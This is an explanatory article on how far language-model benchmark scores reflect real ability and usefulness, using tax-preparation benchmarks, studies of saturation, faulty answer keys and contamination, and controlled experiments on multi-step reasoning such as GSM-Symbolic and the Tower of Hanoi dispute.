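# Benchmark scores and real-world capability: testing language models on multi-step reasoning and agent tasks

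## What a benchmark score measures

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. Developers, buyers and regulators get much of what they know about a model's abilities from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Many benchmarks resemble school exams, with a list of questions, one right answer to each and a percentage score. Others give the model tasks to carry out on a computer and score what it produces.

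Scores on multi-step reasoning and agent benchmarks have risen fast. Most readers want to know whether a model can do a particular piece of real work, and the scores do not settle that. A model may pass a tax law exam and still be little help to an accountant, or fail a badly made test and still be very useful.

### The parts of a test

In a question-and-answer benchmark the model answers each question once, without tools. Each question is an item. Here is one from US income tax:

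> A taxpayer files as head of household for 2024, with taxable income of $26,000. How much is the tax? (A) $2,659 (B) $2,789 (C) $2,792 (D) $2,891

The answer key lists the correct letter for each item (here, C), and accuracy is the share of items on which the model's letter matches the key. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, tells people with taxable incomes under $100,000 to use a printed table, which has a single amount for each $50 band of income. For the band in this item, the amount is $2,792. Most people would instead apply the tax brackets, 10% on the first $16,550 and 12% on the rest, and get $2,789. Bock, Molisee and colleagues found in *TaxCalcBench* (2025) that Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, made this same three-dollar mistake. Options A and D come from reading the wrong column of the table.

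Models answer some benchmark items in free text instead of choosing a lettered option. *TaxEval*, from the model-testing company Vals AI, has more than 1,500 tax questions of this kind, and a second language model compares each answer with an expert's. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the tested model succeeded.

An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action with a tool, sees the result and picks the next action. An agent test gives it a task inside an environment, meaning the files, programs or people that its actions can reach. The harness is the software around the model that passes on instructions, runs the tools and keeps any notes. In DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a test from a laboratory at Columbia University, the agent has 30 minutes to complete a federal tax return for an invented taxpayer. The environment consists of an empty workbook, a fixed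 collection of IRS guidance and a simulated taxpayer, who holds back some facts and answers only the specific question the agent asks. The grader compares the finished workbook with a "gold return". DAPLab derives that return by running the taxpayer's facts through 3,142 coded rules, each of which an accountant has checked against the law.

Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial and its complete record a transcript. It runs several trials per task because a model's output varies between runs.

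The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (September 2026), agents research 193 questions in mostly corporate tax, and a grader marks each final answer against an expert's checklist. Let R be the share of weighted checklist points that the answer earns, and C the share of its cited sources that turn out to be real and authoritative. Then

score = R × (0.7 + 0.3 × C)

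An answer that earns 90% of the points and has half its citations correct scores 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%. It scores zero if it misses any check that the experts marked as essential. Claude Fable 5.1 averages 77.64% under this rule, but scores 49.22% on the same questions when only answers that pass every check count. The lower score is more relevant to a client who needs a complete answer.

### Score, ability and usefulness

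A benchmark score measures how much credit a model earned on a particular set of items under a particular scoring rule. When a model scores 77% on a tax benchmark, people also take the score to mean that the model is good at tax and would do about as well on new tax questions. Some take it to mean that an accountant, or someone with a return to file, would be better off using the model. The score alone doesn't establish either claim, because general ability and usefulness are different from success on the benchmark's items.

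Inferring an ability from success on a benchmark is a generalisation. It holds if the items are a fair sample of what the ability covers and the model had no other way of getting them right. This depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and broke each into four linked parts: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

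Any of these links can fail. One example in the review is the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on its problems would therefore not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

A model may also answer correctly from memory if its training data contains test items or their answers, a problem called contamination. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) complains that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Kearns proposes estimating abilities from results on many benchmarks together, then checking whether the estimates predict scores on benchmarks left out of the calculation.

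Philosophers of psychology disagree about what makes a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes three accounts. The paper favours the one on which a test is valid if its scores correlate with other measurements as a theory of the ability predicts. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that the ability really exist, which is awkward to assert of a language model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane focus on the evidence and assumptions that link a measurement to its interpretation and use. Their account is the most practical for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model, because it considers the intended use.

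Judging a model's usefulness from its ability is an extrapolation. It requires facts about the job that testing the model alone cannot provide, such as what else the work involves, how long someone will spend checking the result, and how serious a mistake would be. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes that even a technically valid score does not always translate into real-world utility. It adds that most widely used benchmarks test models without human involvement, although in practice people often supervise and steer them. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

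Usefulness can also be measured in hours saved, which an accuracy score cannot provide. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafted 7,000 returns for a network of accounting firms. Its headline figure is that accountants saved about a third of their hours on tax preparation. The post also reports about 50% more throughput, but this may well be the same gain, since someone who needs two thirds of the time per return can finish 50% more returns in the same hours. Both figures come from the builders of the product.

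### From a tax question to a tax return

In a whole job, a client who wants her tax return filed sends her accountant a folder with two wage statements, a brokerage summary, a photograph of a receipt and an email mentioning in passing that she has started supporting her mother. The item about the tax on $26,000 is one part of that job and takes a minute, but the rest requires work that the item does not.

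First, someone has to find the information. Srinivasan and colleagues report that data entry alone can take eight hours for returns of medium or high complexity. About a quarter of the necessary files are emails, notes and papers from earlier years rather than tax documents, according to an Accounting Today opinion piece, *"AI can't do accounting" benchmarks are asking the wrong question*. The exam item stated that the taxpayer was a head of household, but here the preparer must work that out, and the remark about the mother may determine the answer.

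The folder also lacks some of the facts the agent needs. An exam item contains everything needed to answer it, so a model never has to ask for more information, but a human preparer does. The Tax Adviser's *What diligence means in today's tax practice* explains that US rules let practitioners rely on a client's information in good faith, but they "must make reasonable inquiries" when it looks incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete. The IRS's *Intake/Interview & Quality Review Policy for SPEC Partners and Employees* applies the same duty to volunteers who prepare returns for free. TaxLab therefore includes a simulated taxpayer who withholds some facts unless asked, so an agent that fails to ask must either leave a field wrong or make something up.

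The steps also depend on one another. Filing status alone affects thousands of later calculations. In 2025, Bock and colleagues gave models 51 fairly simple tax returns with every necessary fact supplied. The best model got 81.22% of the graded lines right but only 32.35% of the returns entirely right. If each return had twenty graded lines and errors were independent, under 2% of returns would be perfect. The real figure is far higher because errors cluster. One early mistake makes many later lines of the same return wrong, while other returns have no errors. A firm therefore cannot work out from a per-line score how many returns it could file without correction.

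Tax preparers also have no official result to compare a return with before filing, because the IRS has no tax engine of its own (software that turns a taxpayer's facts into a finished return). Checking is therefore part of the work. The IRS's *VITA/TCE Quality Site Requirements*, which govern the volunteer programme, list ten conditions for an accurate service. One is certification, which volunteers earn by passing tests. Another covers the client interview and quality review.

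Finally, other people have to be able to use the result. The system that Srinivasan and colleagues describe puts its draft into the firm's tax software and links the values it extracts to the source documents, so that an accountant can approve or correct them. Length also matters, because someone has to read the answer. The experts' reference answers in Tax Agent Bench average 601 words, and the models' averages range from 956 to 2,757.

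### From knowledge quizzes to agent tests

Evaluators moved towards agent tests partly because the quizzes had become saturated, meaning that they no longer separated the best models. They replaced MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic subjects, with a harder version that had ten options per question, but the leading models soon had similar scores on that too. Meanwhile, researchers built tests in which a model has to complete a task. In SWE-bench it repairs real software, and in WebArena it carries out 812 tasks on working copies of websites, after which the grader inspects the state of the site. DAPLab explained the reason for such tests in its July 2026 plan for *TaxBench*, writing that a useful agent "must do more than answer isolated tax questions".

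Interpreting any of these scores requires a human baseline, which is the performance or working time of people on the same tasks. A model that scores 64% is far behind experienced preparers if they score 95%, but slightly ahead if they score 60%. Bean and colleagues found such a comparison in only 32.4% of the articles they reviewed.

In December 2026, the leading models match or beat the human baseline on many exam-style tests, and as agents they carry out research and office tasks that take dozens of steps. By early 2026, the best agents had reached 74.3% on WebArena, compared with 78.2% for people, according to Stanford HAI. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security exercises, their scores had risen from 15% in 2024 to 93%. Agents have also improved quickly at preparing tax returns. In TaxLab's results from autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome on 81.8%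 of returns, and Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right on 64.0%. The best model of mid-2025 had managed about a third of the simpler returns in TaxCalcBench. The two tests differ too much to calculate a rate of progress, but TaxLab is clearly harder because the agent has to discover some of the facts.

### Errors in both directions

A benchmark score can overstate or understate a model's ability. The usual worry is overstatement, because contamination or a grader that accepts shortcuts can raise a score without any gain in ability.

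A published sample item from TaxEval seems to have a wrong answer key. In the item, a married man filing jointly has $300,000 of other income in 2023, receives $20,000 of taxable interest and sells an artwork at a gain of $40,000. The key gives the tax on his investments as $18,280, which is 28% of the gain ($11,200), 24% of the interest ($4,800) and a 3.8% surtax on both ($2,280). However, 28% is the maximum US rate on gains from collectibles, and this couple's income stays within the 24% bracket. Taxing the gain at 24% brings the total to $16,680. Vals AI reports that one model matched the key and the others miscalculated, but any model that answered $16,680 was probably right. Vals AI has since retired TaxEval as saturated, although the top score was only 80.38%. Faulty keys may be part of the reason scores stopped there.

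Graders can also define success too narrowly. Anthropic describes a model that failed an agent test as written, even though it found a better solution for the user.

Testers often do too little elicitation, which is the effort put into prompts, tools and computing time to bring out a model's best performance. In TaxLab, giving GPT-6 Astra access to IRS documents raised the share of returns with every key field correct by 7.3 percentage points. The Accounting Today piece argues that tax benchmarks in general withhold the tax software and client context that any human preparer would have. Its author has run pilots of a rival approach and is hardly neutral, but Bock and colleagues, whose employer makes a tax engine, also conclude that models need such software. Their 32% figure therefore understates what a firm could have got from a 2025 model with a tax engine attached. The model alone would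 have done worse with a client's actual folder, because the testers had already found every fact and put it in order.

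## Studies of question-and-answer benchmarks: saturation, faulty items and leaked answers

The TaxEval question with the wrong answer key is a single case. Several research groups have since examined dozens of question-and-answer benchmarks, and in one case hundreds, to find out how often scores stop being informative and why.

### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 text-only benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They started with benchmarks that large developers cite in their technical reports, added other widely cited ones, and kept only those with clear scoring and a usable leaderboard. They then analysed how saturation related to 14 properties, such as a benchmark's age, its number of items and whether its test data is public.

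They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has merely stagnated, and a new kind of model might spread the scores out again. To put a number on this, they take the gap between the best score (s₁) and the fifth best (s₅) and divide it by the gap's standard error (SE), which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce:

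R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with chance and near 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high, and 14 of those had at least 0.9.

The "nearly half" in Akhtar and colleagues' abstract depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error, which normally shrinks as a test gets longer. They replace the number of items with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 1,000-item test and the fifth best scores 93%. Their formula treats the test as if it had about 32 items, which gives a standard error of 6 percentage points and a high index of 0.89. Counting all 1,000 items gives a standard error of 1.1 points and a low index of 0.03. When they recalculated the index for their benchmarks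 using every item, the order remained almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The study is therefore much better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling. Five models all scoring close to 40% would also produce a high value, so some of the 29 may have stagnated well short of mastery.

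Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The saturated share rose from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation index itself depends on the number of items.

Many designers keep test data private so that the answers cannot leak. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. They attribute this to developers learning the type of question and optimising for it over time, which is possible without seeing the items. Models that get better at the task itself will also saturate a private test. However, the result gives no reason to publish test data, because the sample had only four private benchmarks. If two of them were saturated, for example,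 the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

Expert curation did seem to help. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and a few, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, still distinguished the best models from one another after years of use. A likely reason is that experts can write items hard enough to leave room for scores to improve, whereas keeping items secret does not make them harder. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were also older.

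### What the benchmarks measure

Bean and colleagues conducted a larger review to examine whether the people who build benchmarks give reasons to trust them. They began with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search and then to 522 with a language model, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". In 12.3% of cases the builders took all their items from readily available data. Only 16.0% used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test to compare results, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a two-point lead was more than luck. These percentages are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers of the same article averaged 0.524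 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also misses most agent tests because of its 2024 cut-off.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings, whereas Bean and colleagues studied what benchmark builders wrote. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. But the rankings were often just as similar between a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark as between two benchmarks with the same label.

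In a regression on a subset of the benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as claiming to test the same concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The benchmark BBQ is meant to measure social bias. A typical item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Rankings on BBQ's accuracy score resemble those on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks.

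The result about reasoning and knowledge should be read with caution because the open models in the sample range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Large models beat tiny ones at nearly everything, which makes almost any two ability tests agree. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor, and scores for the two abilities might diverge if one compared only the leading models. Still, a buyer should not count a high reasoning score and a high knowledge score as two independent pieces of evidence.

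### Faulty items

The claim that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, are invalid comes from a misreading of *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). It appears in Stanford HAI's 2026 index, which gives rates of invalid questions ranging from 2% on a mathematics section of MMLU to the 42% on GSM8K.

Truong and colleagues wanted to spare experts from reading thousands of questions, so they looked for suspicious patterns in the answers of dozens of models. They start from the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

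P(model i answers item j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the item's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Under this formula, a more able model has a better chance on every item, so models that get one item right should tend to get any other item right, and the correlation between two items should not be negative. An item that strong models miss and weak models get right breaks this pattern, and a likely explanation is that the item is faulty. For each of nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues passed the 50 most suspicious items to a reviewer.

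On GSM8K, the reviewer confirmed that 42 of the 50 questions were invalid, or 84%. The paper's chart shows the number of invalid questions, as the Stanford AI Lab notes in its summary, and the index seems to have copied these counts as percentages. The index's chart includes values of 9%, 23% and 31%, which are impossible with 50 questions because each one counts for 2%. The correct figure of 84% applies only to questions selected because they looked wrong.

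An estimated 9% or so of GSM8K questions are faulty. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took a sample of 300 questions and checked by hand those where at least one leading model's answer differed from the key. They discarded 26 as badly written and corrected the key for one more. Truong and colleagues, using annotations from the same group, count 88 faulty questions out of 997. Both papers also mention a rate of about 5%, but their own counts support the higher figure. The checks may also have missed faults, since nobody inspected the questions where every model agreed with the key.

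The faults are often simple. One GSM8K question asks for the price of a $20,000 car after three years of depreciation "at a constant rate of 21% per year". The answer key subtracts $4,200 each year and gives $7,400, but the usual reading, 21% of the remaining value each year, gives about $9,861. In another question, four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300. The answer key gives the total as $2,280 instead of $2,180 because it adds the wrong number for one girl.

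Other faults lie in the grader. When Truong and colleagues went through the first 100 GSM8K questions, they judged about 30 invalid, but some 28 of these were grading problems, such as a program that accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". A better program would fix those without any change to the questions. A quoted error rate therefore means little unless it comes with a definition of error. (Coding benchmarks have a similar problem with automatic checks that reject working programs.)

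Even a small share of wrong answer keys can reverse the ranking of two models with close scores. If model A scores 95% and model B scores 93% on a 1,000-item benchmark with 50 wrong keys, A may have answered every item correctly and lost five points to the wrong keys. But it may also have matched some of those keys, by making the same mistakes as the person who wrote them or by memorising them. If A matched 30 and B matched none, A answered 920 of the 950 sound items correctly (96.8%) and B answered 930 (97.9%), so B is the better model despite its lower score.

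Without knowing how often each model matched a wrong key, all one can say is that A's accuracy on the sound items lies between 94.7% and 100%, and B's between 92.6% and 97.9%. Chance adds further uncertainty. If the two results were independent samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.1 points even with a flawless key. (Comparing the models item by item would narrow it somewhat.)

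Revising faulty items can change how models rank. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the faulty items were revised and second from the top afterwards.

Faulty answer keys can also make models look better than they are. Once scores on a test reach about 95%, developers tend to blame the remaining errors on the key and move on to a harder test. Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty items from samples of 15 such benchmarks and found that models still made real mistakes. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink". Several leading models of the time said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Those models are now almost two years old, and their successors may well get this right. But a benchmark in which 5% of the items are faulty cannot show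 whether a model is right 95% of the time or always, and that difference matters a great deal in tax or medicine.

### Leaked answers

Outsiders find contamination hard to prove because the direct method is to search the training data for test items, and developers rarely publish that data. Stanford HAI counts the most capable models among the least transparent. In 2025 Meta disputed accusations that it might have trained Llama 4 on benchmark test data.

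An outside tester can instead write parallel items, which are new questions that match the old ones in type, length and difficulty but that no model can have seen. The tester then runs several models on both sets. Suppose model A scores 95% on the old items and 85% on the new ones, while model B scores 90% and 88%. If the new items were just harder, both models should drop by similar amounts. A's extra loss of eight points suggests that it had memorised part of the old test, or at least that its developer had tuned it closely to that style of question. This comparison depends on the two sets being equally difficult, which the tester should confirm by giving both to people. A variant that takes less work is to change the names and numbers in existing problems, which also tests whether the model's reasoning still works after the change.

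Errors in an answer key can also suggest that a model has seen the answers. Few sensible readings of the carnival question lead to the key's answer of $2,280. A model that gives this answer may have made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, but one that reproduces many such errors has very probably seen the key.

New items protect a test only until someone publishes them. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows how much effort a new test takes in research-level mathematics. Mathematicians submitted research problems that they had solved but not published, so nobody could have trained on the solutions. The organisers chose ten problems and, in October 2026, gave five AI systems one attempt at each. About 30 expert referees scored the proofs without knowing which system had written them. With only ten problems, though, each is worth ten percentage points, so the test is poor at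 distinguishing systems of similar ability.

### Questions about the future

A question about an event that hasn't happened yet has no answer to leak. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, uses such questions to compare experienced human forecasters with bots built on language models. One question from spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide that quarter.

Wilson (2026) analysed the summer 2026 round in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A team of ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question more than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

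The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the tie is consistent with a true lead of roughly six points for either side. It is not consistent with the professionals' twenty-point lead of a year earlier, so the bots' improvement since then is hard to dispute. The tie applies only to teams of the best bots. All 274 bots together trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

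Forecasting tests can still have shortcuts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and entrants see the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had done worse on these questions than the price they were shown. None, including the median superforecaster, had demonstrably done better. A program that copied the price would therefore have beaten most of the field. Even though the answers cannot leak, entrants can still see a good estimate of them, so parity on market questions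 may partly mean that models and superforecasters both stayed close to the price.

Forecasting questions are also slow to score, and they test only one skill. They are a good check on whether models can do well when memorising answers is impossible, but they can't replace tests of other skills, such as an exam in tax law.

### Guessing

Under accuracy scoring, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive zero, so guessing never lowers a score. A blind guess on a question with four options earns a quarter of a point on average.

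A second figure, the guessing rate, separates the two. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either got wrong or declined to answer.

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, an accuracy of 60%. The first has a guessing rate of 50%, so it answers 200 of the remaining 400 questions wrongly and declines the rest. The second has a guessing rate of 5%, so it gives 20 wrong answers and declines 380 questions. As a result, 25% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with about 3% of the second's. An accountant using either model can look up whatever it declines to answer, but she has to find its wrong answers before she can correct them.

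### What people ask models to do

A benchmark with sound items, no leaks and a penalty for guessing may still test things that few people need. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* describes a study by Justin Miller and Wenjia Tang, who compared the content of benchmarks with a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers and over four million prompts to Claude. They sorted the 100 most common tasks into six overlapping groups, of which the largest were technical assistance (65.1%) and reviewing work (58.9%), such as checking a report for tone and clarity. As of May 2025, they found no major benchmark that tested reviewing work or the less common task of putting data into a required format.

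Both datasets describe tasks at work, so they probably undercount students, who have more use for a model that is good at exam questions. The benchmarks in the comparison also predate many of the agent tests of 2026. But one cause of the gap remains, which is that benchmark builders favour tasks they can score easily. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching with a stored answer. This method can't score comments on a colleague's draft, because there is no stored answer to match them against.

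None of these reviews measures how closely benchmark scores reflect usefulness, because none of them tracks the outcome of the work. Miller and Tang used prompts that show what people asked Claude to do, but not whether the answers helped. An accountant could find a test irrelevant to her work even if its answer key is flawless, and she might roughly agree with a test's ranking of models even if it is full of errors. Finding out how well scores reflect usefulness would require testing models and then tracking how the same models perform on the job.

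## Controlled experiments on multi-step reasoning

A tax return is longer than an exam question and also takes more reading, knowledge and judgement. If a model answers the question correctly but gets the return wrong, a tester can't tell from the two scores which of these differences caused the failure. In a controlled experiment, the tester changes only one feature of a task, such as the number of steps.

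Puzzles are well suited to controlled experiments on multi-step reasoning. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules are the same for three disks as for ten, but the shortest solution grows from 7 moves to 1,023, and a simple program can check every move. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for such puzzles because a high score on an ordinary mathematics benchmark could come from reasoning, training on similar problems or a larger computing budget, and the score alone cannot distinguish these causes.

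### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent of one another, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and for n steps it is

P(success) = pⁿ

To find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

n₅₀ = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and a 50% chance of completing about 69. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%, and the model has a 50% chance of completing about 693. These two models would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps, but the second can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains on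 short benchmarks can hide large gains on long tasks. However, even the better model could take on only about ten steps if it had to succeed 99% of the time.

The formula assumes that a model never repairs an error. If a model with 99% accuracy on each step notices and fixes nine of every ten errors before going on, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then 90% rather than 37%, even though its accuracy on single steps is unchanged.

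Errors can also cluster, as they did on the tax returns in TaxCalcBench. A model that gets 99% of steps right on a 100-step task makes one error per attempt on average. It never succeeds if every attempt contains exactly one error, but it succeeds 99% of the time if one attempt in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the rest have no errors.

### Altered school problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. They also varied the length of the questions. In one question, the task is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that (the answer is $31). A longer version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes ($24), and the longest adds a 25% discount on bills over $10 ($18). In a separate set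 of questions, they added a fact that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

They tested 25 models. These three give an idea of the range (accuracy in %):

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant fact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
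| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models of the time were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and imitated steps from their training data. This is hard to reconcile with the results for o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before answering), because extra clauses barely affected its performance. The clauses also made the problems harder as well as longer, since a discount that applies only above $10 is a harder kind of step than another price band.

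Researchers dispute whether new names and numbers lowered scores at all. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drop is not statistically significant under a test other researchers prefer, which allows for chance in both the original and new scores. That test seems the better choice, because a score of 95% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about four points.

The drops in accuracy from irrelevant facts are far too large to be chance. In one question, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices and the model must work out what he pays now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and gave $261.90. Its arithmetic was correct, so it failed at planning, which here means choosing the operations the problem requires.

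The wrong answers are partly due to ambiguous wording in the test. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful person might well think the question is about the food left over.

### The puzzle dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published a much more widely discussed experiment, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, at increasing sizes and used simulators to check each move. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and did the same for a pair of DeepSeek models.

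The written reasoning did not help on easy puzzles. It helped on medium-sized ones, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks, which require 127 and 255 moves. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

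Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen raised two main objections, one of which concerned the length of the answers. A list of Hanoi moves takes about ten tokens (short pieces of text that models read and write) per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out puzzles with more than 12 or 13 disks. Some models' answers also ended early with a note that the full list would be too long.

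Lawsen also objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three, this is impossible for six or more pairs. The experiment included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure.

The objection about River Crossing is right, and the revised paper leaves out those puzzles, along with Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the length limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that had stopped early to save space would have left a correct but incomplete list.

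Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) tested the length explanation. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed on puzzles with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, making legal moves back and forth without finishing.

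On River Crossing, the same model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves lead to a solution. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues had defended their result by noting that the models they tested already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles of that kind, so those particular models probably failed at planning.

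In the Hanoi tests, the models seem to fail at carrying out a plan they already have. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and nearly all of their programs worked, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a textbook exercise that the models may have memorised, but they evidently had the method available. Shojaee and colleagues object that allowing programs would defeat the purpose of testing reasoning. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a model can do unaided, but someone who needed the puzzle's 32,767 correct moves for a practical purpose would want the program.

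The simple formula, which assumes a constant error rate per move, doesn't fit these results well. If half of the attempts at eight disks had gone wrong by move 40, the error rate would be about 1.7% per move. At that rate, about 42% of attempts at five disks, which take 31 moves, would fail, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of those.

### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models could do either the lookup or the addition almost perfectly on its own, so the difficulty was in keeping the total up to date while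 doing both.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model made a new one. Very large models could handle a long record if it was correct, but errors in it still lowered their accuracy.

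Earlier mistakes in the record did not affect reasoning models from the Qwen3 family, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is probably because they worked out each turn afresh without referring back to those answers. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of words a model could process in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 processed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, it made about one error per 9,750 steps.

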